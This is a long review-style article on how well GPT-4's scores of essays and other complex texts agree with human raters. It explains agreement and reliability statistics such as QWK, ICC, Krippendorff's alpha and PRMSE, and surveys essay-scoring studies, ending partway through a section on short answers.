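# How closely GPT-4 matches human raters of complex texts, and how much its ratings vary

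## What it means to use GPT-4 as a rater

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and researchers soon began to use it as a rater, a person or model that assigns scores to texts. Teachers, examiners and paid annotators had done this work before. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and justified it on the grounds that human evaluation is slow and costly.

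Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace machine scoring of essays to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted human scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems used more features and better statistics, but developers still had to train them on essays people had already scored, and the systems often did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-4 needs no such training, because the user can describe the task in ordinary language and send the text. Li and colleagues found 65 studies that compared essay scores from large language models with human scores: three from 2023, 31 from 2024 and 31 from the first eight months of 2025. The studies used GPT-4 more often than any other model.

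### One rating from start to finish

Hackl, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, had GPT-4 rate short answers to questions in macroeconomics. The research team and subject experts wrote the answers, imitating students of differing ability. One answer was that negative expectations can reduce domestic production because people then spend less, and that the government should spend more to reverse the trend.

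The rubric (the written criteria and score descriptions) covered content and style. Each had a scale from one star (very poor) to five stars (very good), and a sample solution served as an example of a five-star answer. The researchers put the rubric, the question and the sample solution into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and told GPT-4 to act as a professor of macroeconomics. They asked it for at most two sentences on the content of the student's answer, then at most two on its style, and finally a star rating for each, with the number of stars repeated in parentheses.

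GPT-4 replied that the answer was correct and covered the essential points but could go further into the role of government. It described the style as appropriate but said the connections could be clearer. It gave four stars for content and four for style. The researchers extracted these two scores and analyzed only them, not the comments. They collected 2,592 such scores over 14 weeks, using answers to eight questions.

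In almost every study, researchers have to extract the score from GPT-4's reply, and the rubric leaves a lot open. Early versions of the Passau prompt produced replies in varying formats, so the team added explicit formatting instructions and examples. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 put its score in double square brackets for the same reason. The published prompt describes only the two ends of the scale. It doesn't define the difference between a three and a four, so the model's ratings there depend on what it learned in training.

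### What makes a rating task complex

The rating tasks in this literature take more judgement than checking a pupil's sum against the correct total, partly because a text can be good in one respect and bad in another. Of the 65 essay studies, 37 used analytic rubrics, which give a separate score for each criterion, and 26 used holistic rubrics, which give one score for the whole. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, went much further and asked for 21 ratings of appraisals, the subjective evaluations of an event that give rise to emotions, according to one family of theories. GPT-4 worked as a "reader-annotator", someone who judges another person's experience from a description of it, and the description does not state the answer.

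Competent human raters also disagree with each other. *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), a study of financial analyses, found that annotators agreed very closely on grammar but rather little on subjective qualities, even when they were experts. Amateurs preferred GPT-4's analyses, while experts preferred those by professional analysts. *Automatically Suggesting Diverse Example Sentences for L2 Japanese Learners* (2025) found that human raters of sentences for language students agreed reasonably well on difficulty but little on anything else. The paper's possible explanations include vague guidelines, fatigue, and a real difference between how learners and native speakers see a sentence.

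GPT-4 is hard to test on complex tasks because the human score is itself a judgement, and another person might have made a different one. When GPT-4 and a human rater disagree, either may be wrong, as Li and colleagues point out.

### Scoring one text and choosing between two

The Passau task was to score a single text. Zheng and colleagues call this single-answer grading; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it pointwise scoring, the other common name. The alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the model is given two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. With either method, the user can add a reference answer, which helps most when the model might not produce the correct answer itself.

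A teacher who has to hand out grades needs scores, but a developer who wants to know which of two chatbots writes better replies needs only a preference. A preference is often easier to give, since two texts side by side show small differences that a ten-point scale may hide. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten texts to 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the two texts can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. Scoring each text separately takes fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judging model changes. The two methods can also be combined, as in one prompt from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), where the model sees two replies together and scores each from 1 to 9.

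Results from the two methods are not interchangeable. Suppose a teacher gives two essays a 4 and a 3 out of ten, and GPT-4 gives them a 9 and an 8. Both rank the first essay higher, but GPT-4's scores are each five points above the teacher's. A high rate of agreement on pairs therefore does not show that its scores can be trusted.

### Tokens and temperature

GPT-4 writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. A one-digit score is normally a single token. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for the content score are 0.60 for a 4, 0.25 for a 3 and 0.15 for a 5. Identical requests would then return a 4 about six times in ten. The temperature setting, T, controls this draw. The software in effect raises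 each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probability of a 4 rises to about 0.81, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.47. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, which is why Hackl and colleagues set T to 0, although in practice this does not guarantee identical output. If the reply contains comments before the score, each of their tokens is also drawn this way, and the probabilities for the score depend on those comments.

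### Agreement, reliability and validity

People who ask whether GPT-4 is a good rater may be asking whether its scores match those of human raters (agreement), whether it gives the same text the same score again (reliability), or whether its scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure (validity). The literature often doesn't distinguish between these questions.

The Passau study, for example, reports high "interrater reliability" in its abstract, but the figure measures how well GPT-4 agreed with itself. Hackl and colleagues explain in their methods that they treated each repetition of the request as a separate rater. A hurried reader would take the figure to mean that GPT-4 scored like a teacher, which the study can't show because it contains no human scores. Measuring GPT-4's agreement with itself is legitimate, but it answers the question about reliability and not the other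 two.

The high reliability figure in the Passau study probably comes partly from the choice of answers. The figure is an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that statistics of this kind can describe the collection of texts while appearing to describe the judge. The Passau answers ranged from a copy of the sample solution to nonsense and strings of symbols, and almost any rater would separate those consistently. Reliability can also differ between criteria. In the study of Japanese example sentences, GPT-4's ratings of difficulty were far more consistent than its ratings of, for instance, variety in sentence structure, even though it ran at nearly deterministic settings and gave all its ratings on one day.

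Reliability is worth checking first because a measure's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, a standard result from psychological measurement stated in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025). A measure with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 with even a perfect criterion. The same paper counts stability across equivalent wordings as a form of reliability, which matters for a rater that works from a written prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this principle by comparing a model with human raters only after the model has passed a test of its own consistency.

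Ratings can be stable and still be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes random from systematic measurement error, and repeating a measurement reveals only the random kind. A rater who always takes one star too many off informal answers will keep doing so. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) gives an early example, in which GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one summarisation system full marks for consistency, meaning fidelity to the source. Because the scores were identical, they carried no information about which summaries were better, and the researchers could not compute a correlation with the human scores. They also found that GPT-4 marked summaries down for reasons unrelated to the criterion being rated.

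Agreement with human raters is better evidence of validity than consistency across repeated ratings, but it is not proof. If human raters and GPT-4 both favor longer texts, they will agree and both be wrong. A more direct test is to edit the text and see how the score responds. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and change it when a small edit does. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judge models this way, so its results describe AI judges as a class rather than GPT-4 in particular. The models scored 0.945 on the first kind of edit and only 0.319 on the second. They tended to detect when a claim had become broader but miss when it expressed a stronger commitment.

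### Which model a paper means by "GPT-4"

"GPT-4" in a paper's title can refer to any of several models. OpenAI released them as dated versions called snapshots. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* reference page, users can lock in one snapshot so that the model's behaviour stays consistent. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists their official names.

| Name in papers | Snapshots |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the original) | gpt-4-0314 (March 2023), gpt-4-0613 (June 2023) |
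| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-1106-preview (November 2023), gpt-4-0125-preview (January 2024), gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also had smaller, cheaper "mini" versions, which are separate models. The name "gpt-4" was an alias that OpenAI could point at different snapshots, and it ended up pointing at gpt-4-0613. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI's standard service dropped the last snapshot of the original GPT-4 in October 2026.

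GPT-4 versions differ enough to affect a rating study. The original could handle 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words, which had to cover the prompt, the text and the reply. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page describes as a cheaper and better version, could handle 128,000. A full research paper would often be too long for the original but fit easily into Turbo. Scores can also change between versions, even when a text fits in both. Zheng and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that their examples came from gpt-4-0314 and might not be fully reproducible with later versions. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) states in its full title that such agreement is specific to model, prompt and institution.

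Many papers give too little detail about which version of GPT-4 they used or how they set it up. Li and colleagues count 32 essay studies under "GPT-4" without separating the versions. They had also planned to record whether each study used prompt engineering or a fine-tuned model (one given extra training for the task), but gave up because the information was so often unclear or missing. The Passau study names its model only as GPT-4. It collected data from April to July 2023, and OpenAI released the second snapshot in June, so a reader cannot tell which snapshot produced which ratings.

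## Choosing the human benchmark and the measure of agreement

A claim that GPT-4 rates texts "as well as a human" can mean that its scores match those of one person, such as a class teacher, that they match the average of several people, or that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The choice of comparison and how ratings are combined can change the measured agreement even when GPT-4's ratings stay the same. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed scores that GPT-4 had given to 1,600 summaries, each of which three experts had also rated from 1 to 5. For relevance, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with those of a single expert and 0.53 with the median of the three. With means in place of medians, the correlation rose to 0.59.

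### What the statistics measure

Suppose a teacher gives five essays 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, and GPT-4 gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. GPT-4 ranks the essays in the same order as the teacher but scores each one point lower. The common statistics give very different values for how well these two sets of scores agree.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of texts with identical scores | 0 |
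| Adjacent agreement | Share of texts with scores at most one point apart | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | Covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance squared difference | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval version) | 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, with chance worked out from all scores pooled | 0.80 |
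| Intraclass correlation (ICC), consistency | Share of variance due to the texts, leaving out differences between the raters' averages | 1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | The same share, counting those differences as error | 0.83 |

Percent agreement is the easiest of these to understand, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. Even if they never looked at the texts, they would agree on about 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05), so agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. It is 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three, so percentages from studies with different scales are not comparable.

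Correlation has a different weakness, because it can be perfect even when GPT-4 and the human raters give different scores. Pearson's coefficient is 1 whenever the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, so it could still be 1 if GPT-4 scored all five essays between 4.0 and 4.4. Spearman's coefficient is 1 whenever the two sets of scores put the texts in the same order. Either coefficient is adequate for picking the ten best applications from a pile, but not for applying a pass mark. Rank correlation also works poorly with short scales. If a rater scores 100 texts on a five-point scale, at least 20 of them must share a score, and Elangovan and colleagues note that statisticians disagree about how well the usual coefficients handle so many ties.

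QWK takes the level of the scores into account as well as their order. Its formula can be written as:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (variance of human scores + variance of model scores + squared difference of the two means)

The denominator is the mean squared difference we would expect if each rater's scores were shuffled at random among the essays. In the example, the mean squared difference is 1, each variance is 2, and the means are 4 and 3, so QWK is 1 − 1/(2 + 2 + (4 − 3)²) = 0.80. Because the differences are squared, one three-point difference counts as much as nine one-point differences.

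A common threshold for accepting automated scores is a QWK of 0.70. In the example, GPT-4 would meet it even though every score is wrong. Testing organizations often also check the difference between the two averages, which they usually want below 0.15 standard deviations. The difference in the example is well over half a standard deviation, so GPT-4 would fail this check.

QWK also depends on which texts are in the sample. Without the weakest and the strongest essay, the teacher's scores are 3, 4 and 5 and GPT-4's are 2, 3 and 4. The error is still one point per essay, but the variance of each rater's scores falls to 0.67 and QWK falls to 0.57. A study whose essays vary widely in quality will tend to report a higher QWK than one whose essays are similar in quality, even if the rater is equally accurate in both.

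Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic, but Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer it because it works with any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and lets the researcher choose how much a disagreement of a given size should count. However, alpha was designed for human raters. Elangovan and colleagues point out that it indicates reliability only if the raters are interchangeable, which a human and a model are not. It also treats disagreement as a sign of random error, while a model's errors tend to recur when it rates the text again. For the relevance scores above, alpha between GPT-4 and the experts' median was 0.25, although the rank correlation was 0.53. A researcher would probably reject GPT-4 as a rater based on the alpha alone, but might well accept it based on the correlation alone.

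The ICC comes in several forms, and a paper that reports "an ICC" without naming the form omits important information, because the value can depend on the form. In the essay example, GPT-4 gets 1 on the consistency form and 0.83 on the absolute-agreement form. There are also separate forms for one rater's score and for the average of several raters' scores. Some studies, like the one from Passau, compute the ICC across repeated runs of one model.

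### The ceiling set by human noise

None of these statistics can be interpreted without knowing how well people agree among themselves. Suppose that each person's score for a text is the sum of two parts, a part T that all the raters share and a personal error E. Suppose also that the errors are equally large for everyone and unrelated to each other and to T. The correlation between two people is then

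r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

A model that captured the shared part perfectly would give T as its score. Its correlation with either person would be the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of that person's scores, which is the square root of r. If two people's scores correlate at 0.62, the perfect model's scores correlate with each person's at √0.62, or about 0.79. The correlation can't be higher because the rest of each person's score is noise.

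Human-human agreement is therefore well below the ceiling. A model that correlates at 0.70 with a human rater exceeds the human figure of 0.62 and, under the assumptions above, is closer to T than one person is. This doesn't show that the model judges better than people do. The average of two people's ratings would also be closer to T, and would correlate with a third person's at about 0.69, because averaging removes noise without adding any insight. T is also whatever the raters have in common, including shared mistakes such as a preference for longer texts.

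Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, turn this comparison into a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment matches the model's performance. They draw panels of one or more people from the available ratings, combine each panel's judgments, and score the panels against other raters in the same way as the model. In the example just given, a model at 0.70 would be equivalent to slightly more than two people. This is more informative than saying only that the model "exceeds human agreement", but it requires several ratings per text.

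The weakest assumption in the derivation is that the model's errors are unrelated to human errors. Resnick and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that can be adapted to essays. Suppose people mark 100 essays as pass or fail and get 90 right. A model that is right about all 100 will agree with the human marks on 90. A second model that repeats all ten human mistakes and adds ten of its own will also agree on 90, but it is right about only 80. No correction for human noise can distinguish these models without information about how the errors are related. Resnick and colleagues think it is generally unsafe to assume that they are unrelated.

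Noisy human ratings can also make a bad rater look good. If two people disagree about a text, a random third score adds no meaningful disagreement, because it either matches one of them or differs from both, as they already differ from each other. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this with simulated ratings. When the simulated people disagreed often, a random rater appeared to match their majority better than they matched each other.

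They recommend splitting the texts by how far the human raters agreed, and their results for GPT-4's relevance scores show why. On the 19% of summaries to which the three experts gave three different scores, alpha was −0.09 among the experts and 0.18 between GPT-4 and their median, so GPT-4 seems to do better than the experts. On the 14% where the experts were unanimous, GPT-4 reached only 0.30. The experts' own alpha on those summaries is 1 only because the researchers selected them for unanimity, so the gap of 0.70 overstates GPT-4's shortfall. The 0.30 is more informative by itself, because visible disagreement among the experts cannot explain it. The rank correlation on the same summaries was 0.69, so GPT-4 apparently put them in roughly the right order but scored them at the wrong level.

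### One rater or the average of several

Researchers usually reduce the noise in human ratings by averaging several raters' scores. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models write one-sentence interpretations of what was said in interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained raters scored 60 of these on accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three of the four scoring each one. The ICC for a single rater was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for the other two criteria. For the average of three raters, it was 0.782 for accuracy and 0.744 for the other two.

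These higher values follow from the lower ones. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.492 and k = 3, this gives 0.744. The figures are approximate because this form of the ICC assumes that the same people rate every text, but here the trios of raters rotated.

Averaging several raters' scores also raises the correlation a model can reach. A perfect model could correlate at about 0.70 to 0.74 with one of these raters, depending on the criterion, and at about 0.86 to 0.88 with the average of three. A model that correlated at 0.55 with a single rater's nuance scores would correlate at about 0.68 with the three-rater average. Readers comparing two studies therefore need to know how many people contributed to each human score before concluding that one model is better.

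Han and colleagues also show how averaging over texts can hide a failure. Their judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not GPT-4. They averaged the scores for each of the five models that had written interpretations and compared the judge's averages with the human averages. The judge's coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of overall quality, the highest of any of its criteria, but five data points are weak evidence. The judge had also given 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score for coherence, so its coherence scores are nearly useless for telling one interpretation from another.

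Resnick and colleagues argue that human ratings usually should not be combined into a single benchmark. They would score the model against each person separately and average the results. They reason that many rating tasks have no correct answer, so the useful measure is how well the model would satisfy a rater chosen at random. Even when a correct answer exists, misrating a text that 90% of people agree on is often worse than misrating one that splits them 60 to 40, but scoring against the majority label counts both errors equally. If the correct answer can be established independently, as when a biopsy settles what a scan showed, they would use that instead of human opinion.

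Their argument is convincing for matters of taste, but for essay grades the right benchmark depends on the purpose. A school that wants to know whether GPT-4 can stand in for whichever teacher marks an essay should compare it with individual teachers. A researcher who wants the best available estimate of writing quality has good reason to use an average of several human ratings, provided the paper reports how reliable that average is.

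Educational testing has another way to deal with noisy human scores, proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) defines it as 1 minus the model's mean squared error divided by the variance of the true scores. A text's true score is, roughly, the average it would get from a very large number of comparable raters. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can estimate the human error and subtract it if at least some texts have two or more human scores. In the essay example, if the teacher's scores contained no error, PRMSE would be 1 − 1/2 = 0.50, compared with a QWK of 0.80.

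Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) proposed PRMSE in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* because the quality of the human ratings substantially affected the traditional statistics. They write that this makes it impossible to compare evaluations that rest on human ratings of different quality. PRMSE allows such comparisons, and researchers can also compute it for a second human rater and compare that value with the model's. But it still depends on the assumption that the model does not share the raters' errors.

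### A formal test for replacing people

None of these statistics establishes how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether that person's ratings or the model's are closer to those of the remaining raters. They recommend at least three human raters, although the test can run with two, and found 50 to 100 texts sufficient in most cases.

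For example, three people might give a text scores of 3, 4 and 5 while the model gives it 4. Excluding the person who gave 5 leaves scores of 3 and 4. The model's root mean squared distance from these is 0.71 and the excluded person's is 1.58, so the model is closer on this text. Repeating this for every text gives the share on which the model was at least as close as the excluded person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both shares.

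The model beats that person if its share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They use a t-test for each comparison and correct for making several comparisons that are not independent. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

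A model can pass while doing worse than a person. With ε at 0.2, a model that was at least as close on 60% of the texts could pass against an expert who was at least as close on 75%, given enough texts. The outcome depends largely on this allowance. When the researchers varied it, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset with ε below 0.05, and nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, which is reasonable, but the researcher should therefore fix ε before seeing the results.

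The test also assumes that the human group is a good stand-in for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their rule always gives the average human score (or the majority label, for categories), so a rater with unusual but better judgment would score worse. Because a researcher could make a model look good by recruiting careless raters, Calderon and colleagues ask users to report how much the human raters agree with each other. When only one trusted expert is available, they suggest testing whether the model or a group of less expert people comes closer to that expert.

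Skewed scores can also make the test too easy to pass. In the same collection of summaries that Elangovan and colleagues used, the experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed the test on this criterion, even though its correlation with the experts across all four criteria was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test for skewed scores.

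They did not test the original GPT-4. GPT-4o, with no examples in the prompt, passed on six of the eight text datasets and failed on the summaries and on a set of expert preferences between chatbot conversations. On the conversations, it matched the expert majority 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, so someone comparing these figures informally would probably have approved it. This failure does not prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because each expert had judged only 82 conversations on average, and a small sample makes the test hard to pass.

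A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), does not require the same people to rate all the texts. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per text, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether alpha falls. By default, it allows alpha to fall by up to 10% of the existing disagreement. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, and alpha may fall by at most 0.04. The researchers tested 18 recent models, none of them a version of GPT-4, on 20 datasets that included images, audio and video. The models passed in 35.3% of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. The result depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt.

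One dataset, a collection of images, came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. It still cannot detect errors that people and models share, and it becomes meaningless when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

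### What studies report in practice

*Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* (Li, Kurimchak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 studies of automated scoring published since January 2023. The review is still in progress, so its figures are preliminary. QWK was the most common measure of agreement, but only 41.8% of the studies used it. This makes the literature hard to summarize, because a correlation from one study can't be compared directly with a QWK from another.

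More worryingly, the review found that 55% of the 107 studies mentioned fairness and 11.2% tested it. An overall agreement statistic is a poor substitute for such a test. Suppose that GPT-4 gives four fifths of pupils exactly the teacher's score, but gives the remaining fifth, who all speak English as a second language, one point less. If the teacher's scores have the same average and a variance of 2 in both groups, QWK for the whole class is about 0.95. To find the problem, the researcher has to compare GPT-4's average score with the teacher's in each group.

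Fairness can also concern the people whose ratings form the benchmark. Omar and colleagues ran their test on ratings of chatbot safety from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed to match the Latinx raters.

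## How close GPT-4 came on essays and student answers

Studies comparing GPT-4's essay scores with human scores have found widely varying agreement. In the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, QWK ranged from 0.00 (no better than chance) to 0.97 (nearly perfect agreement). Most studies reported values above 0.30, but many fell short of the usual 0.70 threshold. GPT-4 usually agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-3.5 did.

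### What the 65 studies add up to

Li and colleagues searched education, psychology and engineering databases, along with a preprint server, for papers that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. They found 291 records and added 18 by hand. After removing duplicates they read 248 abstracts and then 106 full papers. They rejected 41 of these, mostly because the papers gave no figures comparing model scores with human scores.

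In 53 of the review's studies the essays were in English, and in 55 the task was part of language learning. Only seven studies used essays that test knowledge of a subject, such as physics, and only three involved children in elementary school. The review therefore provides much more evidence on grading English compositions than on grading history papers.

Li and colleagues did not calculate an average. They recorded a QWK for 38 studies and only a correlation for another 22, while the remaining five used other statistics. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 and tended to be somewhat higher than the QWKs, as expected, since correlation ignores differences in level. Many studies also reported dozens of values for different prompts, models or criteria. In one, by Lee and colleagues, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59. Some papers gave an average of these values, some the full range, and some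 only the best.

Reporting only the best result inflates agreement even when the researchers make no mistakes. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 50 essays, and each prompt would reach a QWK of 0.50 on a very large sample. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found that the typical 95% interval at this sample size extended about 0.18 on either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 0.09. If the ten errors were independent, the best prompt's QWK would average about 0.64, roughly 1.5 standard errors too high. The actual inflation would be smaller, but not zero, because all ten prompts rate the same essays and share some of the error.

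The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of texts and report agreement on another. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* did this with psychology assignments from three British universities. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on 153 assignments, chose one for each model, and measured agreement on the other 608. Li and colleagues suspect that computer scientists report the best case more often than education researchers do, because they often want to show how well a system can perform. If so, some of the apparent differences between models or methods come from how each discipline reports its results.

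### Essays by university students

Lundgren (2024), in *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, had GPT-4 grade 60 political science papers by master's students at the University of Gothenburg. The papers were about 3,500 words long, and teachers had graded them from 1 to 7. Lundgren tried four prompts: one that only asked for a grade, one that added grading criteria, one that added two reference papers, and one that included the criteria, the reference papers and the expected distribution of grades.

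GPT-4's average grade was between 5.03 and 5.60, close to the teachers' average of 4.95, but it gave only 25% to 35% of the papers the same grade as the teacher, depending on the prompt. Cohen's kappa, which corrects exact agreement for chance, was at most 0.18. GPT-4's grades also varied less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.81 compared with 1.47 for the teachers.

Because more detailed prompts did not help, Lundgren concludes that GPT-4 mainly judged general features such as the quality of the language. That is plausible, but the study did not measure language quality separately, so it cannot test this explanation. Each paper also had only one human grade, so the study cannot show how well two teachers would have agreed. The correlations are also fragile. With the reference papers in the prompt, Pearson's coefficient was 0.43 but Spearman's was only 0.10, which suggests that a few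 unusual papers produced most of the Pearson correlation.

In the 2024 study *Reliability of ChatGPT in automated essay scoring for dental undergraduate examinations*, 69 final-year students at the National University of Singapore each wrote two exam essays, one on an infection and one on an injury. Three members of staff marked every essay out of 40 with a detailed rubric, and a colleague obtained marks from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On the infection question, GPT-4's marks were close to the staff's. They correlated at 0.83 with the average of the three human markers, and their mean was 14.5, compared with 14.9 for the staff.

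On the injury question, GPT-4's correlation with the human average fell to 0.60, and it gave 4.5 marks too few on average. The human markers still agreed fairly well, with pairwise correlations from 0.66 to 0.83, while GPT-4's correlations with individual markers ranged from 0.53 to 0.57. The paper's possible explanations are that the question was broader, used more complex medical terms and had a longer rubric.

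The abstract describes agreement as excellent for both questions, with ICCs of 0.86 and 0.79. However, these ICCs cover all four raters together, so agreement among the three humans can raise them even if GPT-4 disagrees. The separate correlations are better evidence. GPT-4 also missed factual errors, although the rubric required zero marks for them. When one student wrongly recommended scraping the bone to induce bleeding, GPT-4 awarded marks, but the human markers deducted them.

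### Essays by language learners

GPT-4's best-documented success is on much shorter texts. *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues, 2023) used responses from the Duolingo English Test, which gives test-takers five minutes to write. The raters placed each response on one of the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most proficient), or marked it unscorable. The two human raters had trained with the same examples, received feedback on their ratings, and reached a QWK of 0.87 with each other.

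With one scored example per category in the prompt, GPT-4 reached a QWK of 0.81 with one of these raters on 1,175 essays. Duolingo's own scoring system, trained on hundreds of thousands of responses, reached 0.84. Without any examples, GPT-4 did no better on the same essays than a simple program that used only the number of characters, so its agreement with the rater depended heavily on the prompt.

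Yancey and colleagues also compared GPT-4's agreement with human raters across writers' first languages. Its QWK was 0.89 for Spanish speakers but 0.66 for speakers of Telugu, an Indian language. The gap was partly because the Telugu speakers' scores were closer together, which lowers QWK even when the errors are the same size. After the researchers adjusted for this, agreement was still lower for speakers of Telugu, Bengali and Mandarin than for Spanish speakers. They found no sign that GPT-4 favored any group, and they could not tell whether its scores or the human ones were less reliable for these writers.

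Larger studies of GPT-4o give mixed results. Aydın, Kışla and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, reported a QWK of 0.72 on 590 essays by learners of Turkish. The prompt contained a rubric based on the CEFR but no examples, and each essay had one human rater. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a conference paper, used 1,244 essays by non-native English writers from a Cambridge corpus. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.58 with the human scores, so the two shared only about a third of their variance. The abstract reports an ICC of 0.54 but does not say which form. The largest discrepancies were at the ends of the scale.

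These studies report different statistics, but the QWK formula given earlier requires only the two averages, the two standard deviations and the correlation. Lundgren and the dental study report all five, so their results can be converted to QWK and compared with the others.

| Study | Texts | Model | QWK with human scores | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren | 60 master's papers | GPT-4 | 0.17 to 0.34, calculated | Not measured |
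| Dental examinations, infection | 69 exam essays | GPT-4 | 0.82, calculated | Correlations of at least 0.75 |
| Dental examinations, injury | 69 exam essays | GPT-4 | 0.38, calculated | Correlations of 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Yancey and colleagues | 1,175 short English essays | GPT-4 with examples | 0.81 | QWK of 0.87 |
| Aydın and colleagues | 590 Turkish essays | GPT-4o | 0.72 | Not measured |

The two dental results differ almost as much as any two studies in the table, even though they come from the same students, markers and model. About half of the drop on the injury question comes from GPT-4's lower marks, since QWK would have been about 0.60 if the averages had been equal. The other half comes from the weaker correlation. Lundgren's result with the best prompt is double the result with the worst, so reporting only the best would have made GPT-4 look noticeably better.

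### Short answers, and tasks that people find easy

The results don't show that short answers are easier to score than essays, even though the rubric for a short answer often lists what it must contain to be correct. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) collected 890 QWK values from eight studies that used the same public dataset, ASAP-SAS. The dataset contains schoolchildren's answers to ten questions, five on science and five on reading passages. Each value describes one model, trained or prompted in one way, on one question. Of these values, 120 are for GPT-4 and 60 are for GPT-4o.

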